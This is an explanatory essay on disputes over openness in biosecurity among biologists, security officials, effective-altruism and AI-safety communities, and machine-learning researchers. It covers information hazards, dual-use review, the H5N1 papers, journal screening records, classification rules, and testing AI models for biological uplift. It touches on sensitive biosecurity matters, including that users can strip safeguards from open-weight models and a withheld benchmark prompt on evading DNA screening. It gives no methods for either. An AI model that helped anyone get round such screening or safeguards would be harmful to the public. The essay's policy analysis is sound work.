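# How Life Scientists, Security Experts and AI-Safety Communities Clash over Openness in Biosecurity

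## Who disagrees, and the terms they use

Biosecurity guards against the deliberate misuse of biology, for example by a state or terrorist group trying to spread a disease. The related field of biosafety deals with accidents such as laboratory leaks. Accidents are frequent and usually minor, while misuse is rarer and often more severe, according to *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, a report from the AI policy institute GovAI. People in both fields need detailed knowledge of dangerous organisms, and they have argued for decades over who else should have it. Most of the people arguing used to be biologists and security officials, but now that AI systems can help with biology, people who worry about global catastrophes and people who build AI models also play a large part.

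### The four groups

Life scientists are used to publishing their findings. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that universities seldom give tenure for results a researcher withholds, and that funders increasingly require grantees to make their data public. A biologist who holds a finding back may also lose the credit to a rival laboratory. The habit of publishing formed when the main threat was natural disease rather than people who might misuse the research.

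National-security biodefense staff work in government departments, intelligence agencies and the companies that contract with them. They follow a "need to know" rule, under which even a person with clearance receives secret information only if their task requires it. Agencies also practice compartmentalization, which means dividing secret work so that each group sees only its own part. In the United States, an employee who breaks these rules can lose their access or their job and can face criminal charges. These institutions developed in response to hostile states that had weapons programs, read the open literature and hid their own work.

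Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good, is a major funder of work on catastrophic biological and AI risk. Together with AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing harm, it has produced a biosecurity community that withholds ideas if they could help someone cause a catastrophe. Members worry most about an engineered pandemic far worse than any in recorded history. Their standing depends on the trust of a fairly small circle of funders and senior people, so a reputation for discretion brings opportunities that a careless remark can take away.

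Machine-learning researchers release code, data and often the models themselves. They gain standing when other people build on their work, and colleagues tend to discount results they cannot rerun. They have wanted to prevent closed, unreproducible research, in which a few companies hold the best systems and nobody outside can check the claims. The norm is strong enough that *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, objects to treating openness as a goal in itself. The fullest form of openness is open weights, which means releasing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Users can then remove any safeguards the developer built in.

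### Hazardous information and dual-use research

An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, set out the concept after noting how commonly people presume in favor of knowledge. The word "true" matters, since false rumors are a different problem. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's scheme on an EA forum, lists several kinds, and three of them come up constantly in biosecurity:

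- A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out.
- An attention hazard lies in pointing people toward something that is already known.

A journal can deal with a data hazard by leaving a sequence out of a paper, but this doesn't work for an idea hazard, because stating the idea is itself hazardous. Even a warning can create an attention hazard. Lewis and colleagues give a historical example: when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful and started its own program.

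Biologists and the officials who regulate them more often speak of dual-use research, meaning research done for a good purpose but with results that could also be misused. The term overlaps with "information hazard", but it refers to a project with a budget and a principal investigator, which a committee can review, while an information hazard can be as informal as a remark in conversation. The best-known disputes over dual-use research concern gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities, and specifically those that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

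So much of biology is dual use to some degree that governments have had to choose a narrower set to regulate. When Lewis and colleagues wrote, US policy covered a project only if it fell into one of seven categories of experiment and used an organism on an official list. They could easily imagine hazardous work that would meet neither condition. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, written by Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) for the policy research organization RAND, tried to join the two vocabularies. It defined an "information hazard of concern" as one that could do broad harm with little or no modification, in nearly the same words that the US government uses for its regulated class of dual-use research.

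Managed access is a middle ground between full release and full secrecy, in which vetted users get data or tools under conditions. DNA synthesis screening shows why people want this. Companies that make DNA to order check who is ordering and whether the sequence is dangerous, so they need to know which sequences to look for. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by a careers organization with roots in EA, one biosecurity expert complained that the government gives screeners only some of the sequences it worries about. An official trained to share information only with people who need to know it might see nothing wrong with that, since every extra copy of the full list is another chance for it to leak.

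### What AI added

A large language model (LLM), such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, is a general AI system trained on text. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological parts. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) separated the two because they seemed likely to raise risk in different ways. An LLM explains and adapts existing knowledge, so it could let many more people attempt what only a few can do today, while a biological design tool could let already skilled people do things that nobody can do today. Sandbrink feared the effect of combining the two, which was mostly speculation at the time.

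According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialized biological tools for users who type instructions in everyday language. It is still unclear how much this adds to the overall risk. Most of the specialized tools have open weights, and only 3% of 375 surveyed had any safeguards.

Much of the argument about AI and biology is about uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task compared with what they could do without it. Researchers can measure it by giving some people the AI system and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do. The tasks are usually harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because a realistic test might break a weapons treaty and its results could be an information hazard. The word is also used more loosely.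 In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind Claude, explains significant uplift as giving a malicious person capabilities they could not find anywhere else, which is a higher bar than helping them more than a search engine would.

People who doubt that uplift is large often point to tacit knowledge, meaning skills such as laboratory technique that are learned by doing and hard to write down. Sandbrink argues that a chatbot can do little about the muscle memory of handling a pipette, but may well supply the small adjustments to a procedure that experienced people know and never publish. There is some evidence for the second claim. In a test that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. However, the test measured only advice, which people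 still have to carry out.

AI companies now test their models for biological risk before release, which is the main reason the groups have to work together. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. By June 2026 Anthropic had reached a stronger conclusion, that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

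No single group can reach a judgment like that alone. Biologists can tell whether a model's answer would work in the lab. Much of the relevant data is classified, especially data on what states do, so somebody in the project needs a clearance. Safety researchers design the tests and do much of the red-teaming, which means probing a system as an adversary would to find its weaknesses. Machine-learning researchers get the model to perform at its best and train the filters that block dangerous requests. The pool of people is small. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, estimated that the expert tests behind Anthropic's conclusion may have involved fewer than ten experts.

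Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, lists about twenty organizations that do or fund this kind of work, including AI evaluators, DNA screening firms, government institutes and foundations. Some are boundary organizations, which answer to two or more communities and produce work that each can use. A single document can follow the customs of more than one group. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents, was released publicly, as machine-learning custom requires, and AI firms already use it before releasing models. Its developers left out one prompt, on evading DNA screening, and cited attention hazard as a reason for caution.

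### An invented example

Suppose a university team uses an AI model with open weights to predict which samples of bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, will survive freezing and thawing. The team expects it to do little better than guessing, but it gets 85 out of 100 right. These predictions are useful for storing samples but not for hurting people. However, the model wasn't trained for this task, so nobody knows what else it can predict about viruses.

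The biologist who leads the team drafts a paper with the full sample list and asks other laboratories to repeat the work. The university's biosafety office doesn't object, since the viruses are harmless. The biologist thinks that a security official who wants to withhold a freezer study is wasting it, and that the EA researcher has a list of fears that no experiment supports. The biologist considers the machine-learning colleague an ally, but a little too quick to trust a score from 100 samples.

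A government biodefense analyst asks who has seen the result and who paid for it. If a government contract funded the work, classification rules may settle whether it can be shared, regardless of anyone's opinion. If not, the analyst writes a memo to cleared colleagues, who compare the finding with what they know about foreign programs but never tell the research team their conclusion. The analyst thinks the biologist is doing an adversary's research for free. The analyst also sees the EA researcher's circle of trusted friends as amateur secrecy without vetting or legal backing, and the machine-learning researcher's plan to post everything online as irreversible.

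The EA researcher worries about revealing that the model contains more information about viruses than its developers thought, because that could prompt people to look for what else it contains. The freezer data itself is not a concern. The researcher therefore consults two trusted colleagues, tells the developer privately, and asks the team to wait. The EA researcher thinks the biologist is focusing on the virus and overlooking the risk from the model, the analyst will file a memo that warns nobody outside government, and the machine-learning researcher is about to publicize a finding that should stay quiet.

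The machine-learning researcher turns the 100 samples into a public test, posts the code, and invites people to beat the score. Anyone can already download the model, so silence seems to this researcher to protect nothing, and it keeps defenders from learning what the model can do. The researcher welcomes the biologist's paper but points out that it will take months, and objects that the other two are asking everyone to accept a danger they won't describe.

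Part of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about who would misuse the research. Lewis and colleagues reason that if the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, sharing an easily discovered fact adds little risk, because they already know it or soon will. If they are many and unskilled, some of them would never make even an easy discovery alone. Someone thinking of a foreign weapons laboratory and someone thinking of a lone amateur can therefore read the same paper and reach opposite conclusions about sharing it.

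A formal procedure would help somewhat. Atanda and colleagues propose one in which researchers score probability and impact on five-point scales before, during and after a project, and an independent body checks the scores. Low-risk work goes ahead without restriction, high-risk work may go ahead with methods or data held back, and in rare cases the project stops. The biologist would be scoring the freezer study, which would presumably score low, while the EA researcher would be scoring whatever else the model can do. If they took their disagreement to the newspapers, they would create an attention hazard regardless of who was right.

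### Overlap and division

People don't fit neatly into these types. Turner started as an academic, spent years at a contractor where "the badge said industry but the work was for the US government", and is now back at a university working on AI and biosecurity. Lewis and colleagues included people from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed and EA donors supported, and from the health security center at Johns Hopkins.

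A person's community doesn't determine what they think, either. The experts who spoke to 80,000 Hours included policymakers, grantmakers and researchers, some in the EA community and some outside it. One thought people with sensitive information should be "significantly less conservative" about sharing it. Another would disclose information publicly only when absolutely necessary, and worried that merely admitting a harm is possible can be dangerous. 80,000 Hours reported in a later part of the series that there was no consensus on AI either.

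Institutions can also take unexpected sides. In 2001 Australian scientists published an experiment in which an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, and critics feared that someone might alter smallpox in the same way. The Australian government judged it safer to publish, partly so that other laboratories would not make a similar virus by accident. Biologists at the scientists' own institution thought that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work.

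## The life scientists' case for openness and self-government

Most life scientists who defend openness think that science protects people best when its results are public, and that scientists themselves should deal with the occasional result that is too dangerous to share. Biologists have been dealing with such results since the 1970s, at conferences, in journal offices and on advisory boards, and have withheld very little.

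### Norms, credit and data

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science. Universalism means that scientists judge a claim on its evidence, whoever makes it. Communism, which later writers renamed communalism, means that they treat findings as common property. Disinterestedness means that they put the advance of knowledge ahead of private gain, and organized skepticism means that they don't accept a claim until others have tested it. Communalism rules out secrecy, and so does organized skepticism, since nobody can test a result they haven't seen.

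Merton later explained why ambitious people go along with this. A scientist can't usually sell a discovery about how a virus enters a cell, but can claim credit for finding it first by publishing. An official who asks a biologist to keep a finding quiet is therefore asking the biologist to give up most of the reward for the work, and usually has nothing to offer in exchange. Young scientists are least able to give up that credit. Philip Campbell, then editor-in-chief of *Nature*, told a committee in 2016 that uncertainty about publishing and getting credit may keep them out of a field, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a report from the US National Academies.

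Genome researchers took common ownership further than most. In February 1996 the leaders of the publicly funded Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to post any assembled stretch of DNA longer than about 1,000 letters in a public database, if possible within 24 hours. Laboratories would release the data before they had analyzed it or written a paper. The leaders hoped these Bermuda Principles would keep laboratories from hoarding data and put the sequence in the public domain before anyone could patent it. Members of a big project could accept this because they would get credit for the whole genome anyway. But a small laboratory that gives away its data may see a faster group publish first, so a later agreement on genome data asked users to let the producers publish their own overall analysis.

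Funders have since made sharing a condition of their grants. Since 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required applicants whose projects will generate scientific data to submit a plan for managing and sharing the data. Since July 2025 it has also required papers from its grants to be free to read as soon as they are published. Many biologists share their work even earlier by posting preprints, which are manuscripts put online before peer review. In *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021) credit preprints with speeding up discussion, helping people collaborate across fields and helping early-career researchers.

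### Correction, speed and fairness

Mistakes get corrected sooner when many people can see them. In January 2020 a group in India posted a preprint suggesting that the new coronavirus contained pieces of HIV. Other scientists quickly pointed out that the matching fragments were short enough to turn up in many organisms, and the group withdrew the paper within days.

Open science can also correct mistakes about how dangerous research is. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* printed two papers on what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin that no available antitoxin could stop, and the authors agreed to leave out the genetic sequence. Later work showed that an existing antitoxin did stop it. According to the National Academies, some people argue that this work and the Australian mousepox experiment were less useful for misuse than they first seemed, and that nobody would have learned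 this if a wide range of experts hadn't been able to examine the research. It's a fair argument, although a vetted group of specialists might have found the same thing.

Defenders of openness also think it helps the people who respond to attacks. In *Dual-use results and scientific journals*, a talk to the US government's biosecurity advisers, Campbell (2005) quoted the geneticist Paul Keim on the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters. Keim said investigators could not have developed their high-resolution system for the case if the anthrax genome had been secret. But he did not oppose all limits on openness, and several years later he chaired the government's biosecurity board when it recommended cutting details from two flu papers.

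Since 2020, defenders of openness have had an excellent example of how sharing speeds up research. On 11 January that year, a team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai released the genome of the new coronavirus on a public website, with the help of Edward Holmes, a virologist in Sydney. A German group had a diagnostic test ready within days. The genome also allowed the US company Moderna and government scientists to start on a vaccine before they had a sample of the virus. They settled on a design on 13 January and gave a volunteer the first dose on 16 March. Secrecy had already caused some delay, because Chinese laboratories had decoded the genome more than a week before Zhang's release but the authorities restricted publication. Musunuri and colleagues, who mostly write about the dangers of pandemic research, agree that rapid sharing was vital.

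However, this case favored openness about as strongly as any could. The virus was already spreading, so an attacker could learn little from its genome that wasn't already available in nature, and thousands of people around the world needed the genome for their work. The case is weaker evidence for openness about a laboratory result that describes a danger nobody has yet encountered.

The fairness argument is that restrictions fall hardest on people who are already disadvantaged. A well-funded laboratory in Boston can repeat an experiment, pay for journals and phone the author. A public health laboratory in a poor country often depends on what is free online, and would probably wait longest for approval if access to sensitive work required vetting. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records one participant's suggestion, at a 2025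 workshop, to ask scientists with fewer resources to help design any access controls.

Poorer countries have sometimes found full openness unfair too. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO). It objected that foreign companies were using its viruses to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. GISAID, a database for flu sequences that opened in 2008, was partly a response to such complaints. Anyone can use it for free after giving their name and accepting its terms. Users must credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and not pass the data to people who haven't signed up. During the Covid-19 pandemic, laboratories that might have hesitated to give data away without conditions deposited millions of coronavirus genomes there.

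GISAID shares data openly but sets conditions to protect credit. It doesn't grade sequences by how dangerous they are, and registered users can download them freely, so it would do little to stop a patient attacker. It does show that researchers will accept registration and rules if they get something in return. Some still find it too closed. In 2021 hundreds of scientists called for coronavirus genomes to go into fully open databases, and others have complained that GISAID cut off users without a clear explanation.

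### Asilomar, the model for self-government

Biologists' idea of how to govern themselves comes from the early days of genetic engineering. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and as far as anyone knows, they did. The following February about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to start again. The organizers drafted a statement that matched precautions to the estimated risk of each type of experiment. The precautions included using weakened bacteria that would not survive outside a laboratory. The organizers also advised against a few experiments altogether. In 1976 NIH issued similar guidelines for everyone it funded, and an advisory committee reviewed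 the riskier proposals.

Biologists remember Asilomar as a success because scientists acted before any accident or law. Research resumed within a couple of years, and NIH relaxed the rules as the feared harms failed to appear. But it is an awkward precedent for disputes about publishing. The organizers left deliberate misuse off the agenda, gave outsiders little say, and restricted experiments while leaving everyone free to publish. The moratorium also depended on a small field whose members could agree to stop. By 2005 Campbell thought a moratorium of this type was impractical for synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological parts.

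### The editors' statement, the Fink report and NSABB

Publishing became a security question after the anthrax letters of 2001. Critics of the mousepox paper soon criticized two more, a 2002 paper on building poliovirus from synthetic DNA and another comparing a smallpox protein with its counterpart in the vaccine virus. On 9 January 2003 scientists, editors and security experts held an open workshop at the National Academy of Sciences, and the next day a smaller group met to agree on a policy. The result was the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003).

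It had 32 signatories, including the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a few government officials, and Eckard Wimmer and Ariella Rosengard, who had worked on the poliovirus and smallpox papers. They wrote that an editor may sometimes conclude that "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits", in which case the authors should modify the paper or the journal should not publish it. They admitted that they couldn't define such papers in advance. They insisted that papers contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work, because a strong biodefense also depends on verified results.

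Each journal worked out its own procedure. *Nature* found advisers with defense connections, some of them at national laboratories in the US and at Porton Down in Britain, and set up a small group of senior editors to consider their advice. Its editors thought a checklist would miss risks nobody had anticipated, so they simply asked reviewers whether publication might be undesirable for security reasons. The advisers' names and advice stayed confidential.

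The signatories chose self-government under the threat of outside regulation. According to Campbell, people from the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security came to the meeting and wanted scientists to regulate themselves, while "potential action by Congress loomed large". Hagmann noted in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*, a news report from that year, that some people saw the statement as an attempt to pre-empt heavy-handed regulation. The Public Library of Science, an open-access publisher, objected to editors censoring anything, while an official at the Centers for Disease Control wanted them to restrict key details.

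Later in 2003 a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink, who had also signed the editors' statement, released what biologists call the Fink report (formally published in 2004). It named seven kinds of experiment that deserved closer scrutiny, such as work that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. It wanted the local committees that already checked laboratory safety to review these experiments before they began. The committee proposed no new power to suppress results, and it warned that American restrictions would achieve little if other countries didn't adopt them.

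The Fink committee also asked for a national advisory board, and the US government responded by creating the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board advises the health department and other agencies but can't issue orders. In 2007 it proposed extra oversight only for "dual use research of concern", meaning research that someone could directly misapply to cause harm. The scientist running each project would make the initial assessment of whether it qualified, and the board expected that few would.

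The government seldom sent the board a paper. Harris, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, counted six manuscripts in more than a decade (Harris 2016). Two of them, in 2005, described the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic, and a third that year compared smallpox genomes. The board recommended publishing all three, with added text about safety and the benefits to public health. In 2011 it reviewed a paper on an anthrax vaccine, decided the paper's main problem was weak science, and suggested revisions. The journal *Vaccine* published it. The other two manuscripts were about H5N1 flu.

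### The H5N1 papers

By 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each used NIH funding to alter H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier told a conference about his result before it was published. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, and newspapers soon learned that he planned to publish the details in *Science*. Kawaoka had submitted his paper to *Nature*.

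NSABB reviewed both papers and voted unanimously that the journals should print the conclusions but leave out the mutations and the methods that would let someone repeat the work. Its members also wanted a way to give the full versions to researchers who had a legitimate need for them.

Nobody had built one, and the government couldn't force the journals to cut anything. Under a 1985 directive from President Reagan, the US government can restrict the results of federally funded basic research only by classifying them, unless a statute applies. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* (2018) points out that this left a choice between full publication and classification, and that classifying the flu papers was impractical because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories. The director of NIH told the board that it had no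 authority to redact manuscripts.

Export law made redaction harder still. The US exempts basic research from export licensing on the understanding that scientists will publish it. If they agree to cut a passage, the exemption can lapse, and they may need a license to show that passage to a foreign colleague, even one working in the same American laboratory. Lawyers who advised the National Academies thought stricter export rules could backfire by leading researchers to skip a security review and publish at once to keep the exemption. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export license before he could send his paper to *Science*.

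In early 2012 about 40 flu researchers began a pause in this kind of experiment that lasted a year. That February WHO brought together flu and public health experts, who favored publishing in full. They saw no practical way to keep the details confidential while sharing them with everyone who needed them in many countries. They also thought specialists could work out what was missing, since the methods were not new. There was also concern about a 2011 WHO agreement under which countries share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. Governments might stop sending samples if they couldn't see what foreign laboratories learned from them. Some critics said WHO had decided the meeting's outcome by inviting so many flu virologists.

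In March the board considered revised papers and new information about the experiments and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, which it still wanted reworded. Both journals published the revised papers that year with their data and methods, so the dispute changed the text and delayed publication by several months.

The government's rules changed more. In March 2012 it introduced the federal reviews that cover only listed organisms and certain kinds of experiment. The next month it took the review of specific experiments out of the board's charter. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential* (2012) gave Congress tougher options, such as mandatory federal review before publication and licenses for researchers, but Congress did not take them up.

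### How rarely editors withhold a paper

In *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, Rappert (2014) collected several counts of what happened to papers and grant applications after the 2003 statement. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) publishes some of the journals most likely to receive papers that raise dual-use concerns. According to Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023) in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, it has never rejected or redacted a paper over those concerns.

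| Who checked | What they flagged or reviewed | Stopped for security reasons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals, to mid-2005 | More than 500 manuscripts on listed dangerous agents | None | Campbell |
| ASM journals, after the 2003 statement | 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts | None | Rappert; Gordon and colleagues |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 28 of 74,000 biology submissions | None | Rappert |
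| *Nature*, 2015–2016 | 6 papers | None | National Academies |
| NSABB, 2005–2016 | 6 manuscripts | None | Harris |
| Wellcome Trust (a British funder), 2009–early 2014 | 2 grant applications | None | Rappert |

Nature Publishing Group flagged about one biology submission in 2,600. Across all journals, Harris could find only two papers that editors had rejected because they and the authors couldn't agree on cutting sensitive information. One dealt with smallpox and diagnostic tests, and its author published it elsewhere. The other modeled anthrax attacks. Harris knew of two more papers, both on botulinum, that were published in 2013 with material omitted.

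Officials occasionally intervened after a journal had accepted a paper. In 2005 the health department objected, after a reporter called, to a PNAS paper that modeled a botulinum toxin attack on the milk supply. The academy briefly held the paper while it talked to officials, then published it. Campbell blamed a lack of guidelines, which he thought made officials too cautious.

Most journals have little experience with security review. In one survey of 127 chief editors in 27 countries, only 11 had any, and none reported ever refusing a paper on security grounds. About three quarters agreed that editors have a responsibility to consider the security risk. When Harris wrote, nine in ten journals without a policy on dual-use research had no plans to write one.

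Individual scientists may hold back more than editors do. In 2007 the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) surveyed American life scientists, publishing the results in 2009. They emailed a random sample of 10,000 of the 24,194 life scientists in AAAS with valid addresses, and 1,570 (about 16%) completed the survey. Of the 1,744 who answered the relevant question, some of whom didn't finish the survey, 260 (15%) had changed their behavior because of worries about dual-use research, although no rule required it. Some had dropped a project or a collaboration, and others hadn't communicated their results. Many made these changes while designing research or choosing collaborators, so no editor would have seen them.

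The committee that ran the survey warned against applying these figures to life scientists in general, because people who work with dangerous agents may have been more likely to reply. If everyone who didn't answer had changed nothing, the share who had made changes would be under 3%. Even so, some committee members had expected less restraint. They were uneasy about one form of it. A few respondents regarded foreigners as security risks, and others may have avoided working with them for that reason, a decision they wouldn't have had to justify to anyone.

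The respondents' opinions fit the journals' record fairly well. Of the respondents, 87% wanted lead scientists to make the initial assessment of their own work, 82% wanted professional societies to have codes of conduct, and 57% thought journals should have policies. Only 26% wanted more federal oversight, and 21% supported restricting the publication of findings because of their dual-use potential.

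### Preprints and models outside the journals

Security review at a journal depends on the paper still being private when the editor reads it, but often it is already public. The signatories of the 2003 statement noted that scientists also share results at seminars, at meetings and online, and preprints have since become routine. An author may post a manuscript months before a journal decides on it, which gives anyone who wants the details time to copy them. Withdrawing a preprint works well enough when it contains a mistake, as with the supposed HIV fragments, but not when it contains accurate information that could be misused. Musunuri and colleagues doubt that peer review reliably catches dual-use risks, but they still think preprints remove a safeguard, and they want authors to consult experts and authorities before posting.

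bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, does screen submissions for biosecurity risks. This check is quicker than peer review, and an author who fails it can post the file somewhere else.

AI models and software weaken the journal's position further, because a paper may be the least important part of what a laboratory releases. At the 2025 workshop, Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that developers can release code, data and model weights at any stage, on almost any platform. "There's a lot of people developing these tools that don't care about publications," he said. Gitter still wanted "open science by default", with controlled access only where there is a very specific need. He thought developers should consider the risks long before release, and in some cases not do the research.

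Other participants disagreed about how much riskier a code repository is than a journal. Some said that users can copy a program, change it and pass it on, while others replied that much of the code online is hard to get running. A harder problem is that a tool may be harmless until somebody combines it with another, and a journal editor who sees one submission at a time has no good way to judge that risk.

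Some developers now arrange their own reviews. EvolutionaryScale, a startup that makes protein language models, asked outside experts to assess its ESM-3 model before release and left millions of viral sequences out of the training data. The company's Nick Sofroniew called this cautious and said it made the model worse at some tasks that vaccine researchers care about. The review resembles the process *Nature* set up in 2003, but with a private company in the editor's role.

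### How defenders and critics read the record

Defenders take the low numbers to mean that dangerous papers are rare and that editors who look closely usually find good reasons to publish. The head of the NIH institute that paid for much of US biodefense research reportedly said that NIH had never concluded in hindsight that it shouldn't have funded or published a project. Campbell also argues that if one country restricts publication, its scientists can publish or work abroad, so the restrictions protect nobody. *Nature*'s editors could not say who would hold redacted data or how a university could keep it secret. In 2012 they decided as a general policy not to redact key findings or send them only to selected people. Bruce Alberts, then the editor of *Science*, was more open to redaction and called for an international system that would give access to sensitive results on a need-to-know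 basis.

Critics argue that the people who make the decisions all want to publish. According to Harris, researchers need papers for their careers, university reviewers don't want to make trouble for colleagues who may one day review them, and editors regard restrictions as an attack on science. Funders also have reason not to find fault with work they chose to support, and NIH funds both NSABB and much of the research. Many of these people also lack training. British researchers who held seminars with some 3,000 life scientists between 2004 and 2008 found that very few had thought about how their work could be misused. In *H5N1* (2014), Ehrlich, a retired judge who had served on NSABB, regretted that there was still no consensus on oversight. Harris reports that Ehrlich wanted an independent presidential commission instead.

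Rappert also finds the figures odd because reviewers kept finding almost nothing even though the US spent billions of dollars more on biodefense after 2001, much of it on the kind of work that ought to raise concern. Sam Weiss Evans, in *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), suggests that reviewers were looking in the wrong places. Officials concentrated on lists of known pathogens, but new dangers are most likely to come from the fields that get the least attention.

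A screen would report almost nothing if there were few dangerous papers, but also if the screeners couldn't recognize them, so the numbers alone can't show which is true. Harris, despite her criticisms, expects the number of risky manuscripts to stay small. Independent experts could help answer the question by rereading a sample of the papers that passed, as some researchers have begun to do with preprints. In the H5N1 dispute, the board unanimously recognized a danger, but the government had no means of acting on its advice. This suggests that self-government as biologists have practiced it can delay a paper and improve its wording, but can't reliably withhold one if the authors and the journal want to publish.

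The scientists and their critics agree more about when research should be reviewed. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall side with the scientists in most of these arguments, but their *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) concludes that the category has not clearly identified which research needs extra scrutiny. Imperiale also thinks it is unfair to ask journals to screen research, and wants funders to identify risky projects at the start. ASM told the White House in 2023 that review should happen well before publication. Harris, one of the critics, makes much the same recommendation.

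Journal practice still varies in 2026. ASM has one of the most thorough procedures. It searches manuscripts automatically for listed agents and worrying phrases, has people answer questions about each paper's dual-use potential, and sends flagged papers to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee with current and former NSABB members. Some large publishers ask authors to disclose whether their work falls under dual-use rules, and reserve the right to decline a paper or remove it after publication. *Science* has tried a middle option, publishing a paper in 2025 with its sensitive data under tiered access. Many journals have relied on government rules to catch problems earlier, and in the US those rules have been unsettled since a 2025 executive order on gain-of-function research.

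The journals have no common policy, and editors haven't wanted one. When the Council of Science Editors discussed a single framework for all journals, those present agreed almost unanimously that it would be problematic, according to the council's magazine, Science Editor. They were unsure whether an editor who rejects a dangerous paper should warn the next journal to receive it, and left that to be decided case by case.

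## The security case for sharing only with those who need to know

Many officials think a dangerous finding should go only to the people who can act on it, because the government can release a secret later but can't undo publication. A US biodefense official often has the legal power to keep a finding secret, while a journal editor who receives a dangerous paper has to persuade its authors to change it.

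### Clearance, need to know and compartments

The US rules on classified information come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009 (full text on the White House's *21st Century Government* page). It was still in force in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the director of the office that oversees classification. To see classified information, a person must be found eligible by an agency (usually called having a clearance), normally after a background investigation, sign a nondisclosure agreement, and need to know the information for an authorized government task. The three levels of secrecy, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect how much damage a leak could do.

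A microbiologist with a Top Secret clearance who tests vaccines may not read the intelligence report that explains why the agency chose those vaccines, unless the tests require it. Compartmentalization restricts access further by letting a handful of senior officials create "special access programs" for especially sensitive subjects, each open to only a few people. Two teams can then work on parts of the same problem without knowing about each other.

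Most people who mark a document secret are following a classification guide, in which an agency lists what must be secret about a subject, at what level and for how long. *Security Classification of Biological Warfare (BW) Vaccines and Associated Topics* (1990), a paper from the US Army Surgeon General's office (OTSG), shows how this worked in biodefense. Medical research on protecting people was generally unclassified, and so were the quantity and location of vaccine supplies. Complete inventories were Secret, as was anything that revealed serious deficiencies in US defenses. When the paper appeared, American troops were gathering for the Gulf War, and the office also treated current vaccine stocks and the progress of immunization as Secret.

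A guide can also make a contractor's new finding secret:

1. Before the work starts, the agency prepares a guide, and a senior official approves it.
2. A scientist on the contract discovers something and checks it against the guide. If it matches a listed topic, the scientist marks it at the listed level. Nobody has to make a new decision, because the official who approved the guide has already made it.
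3. If the guide doesn't cover the finding but the scientist thinks it should be secret, the scientist protects it and sends it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.
4. Once the finding is classified, the scientist can discuss it only with people who meet all three conditions, which may exclude colleagues at the same company.

One government expert who spoke to 80,000 Hours illustrated this with a deliberately silly example. If a contractor figured out how to kill a million people with a paperclip, the idea might be secret automatically, even though the contractor had only just thought of it. The expert's more serious point was that researchers outside government have no similar procedure. The 2009 order covers only information that the government owns, controls or commissions. A privately funded university biologist who finds something equally alarming may not know whom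 to tell, and the expert wanted guidelines for such people.

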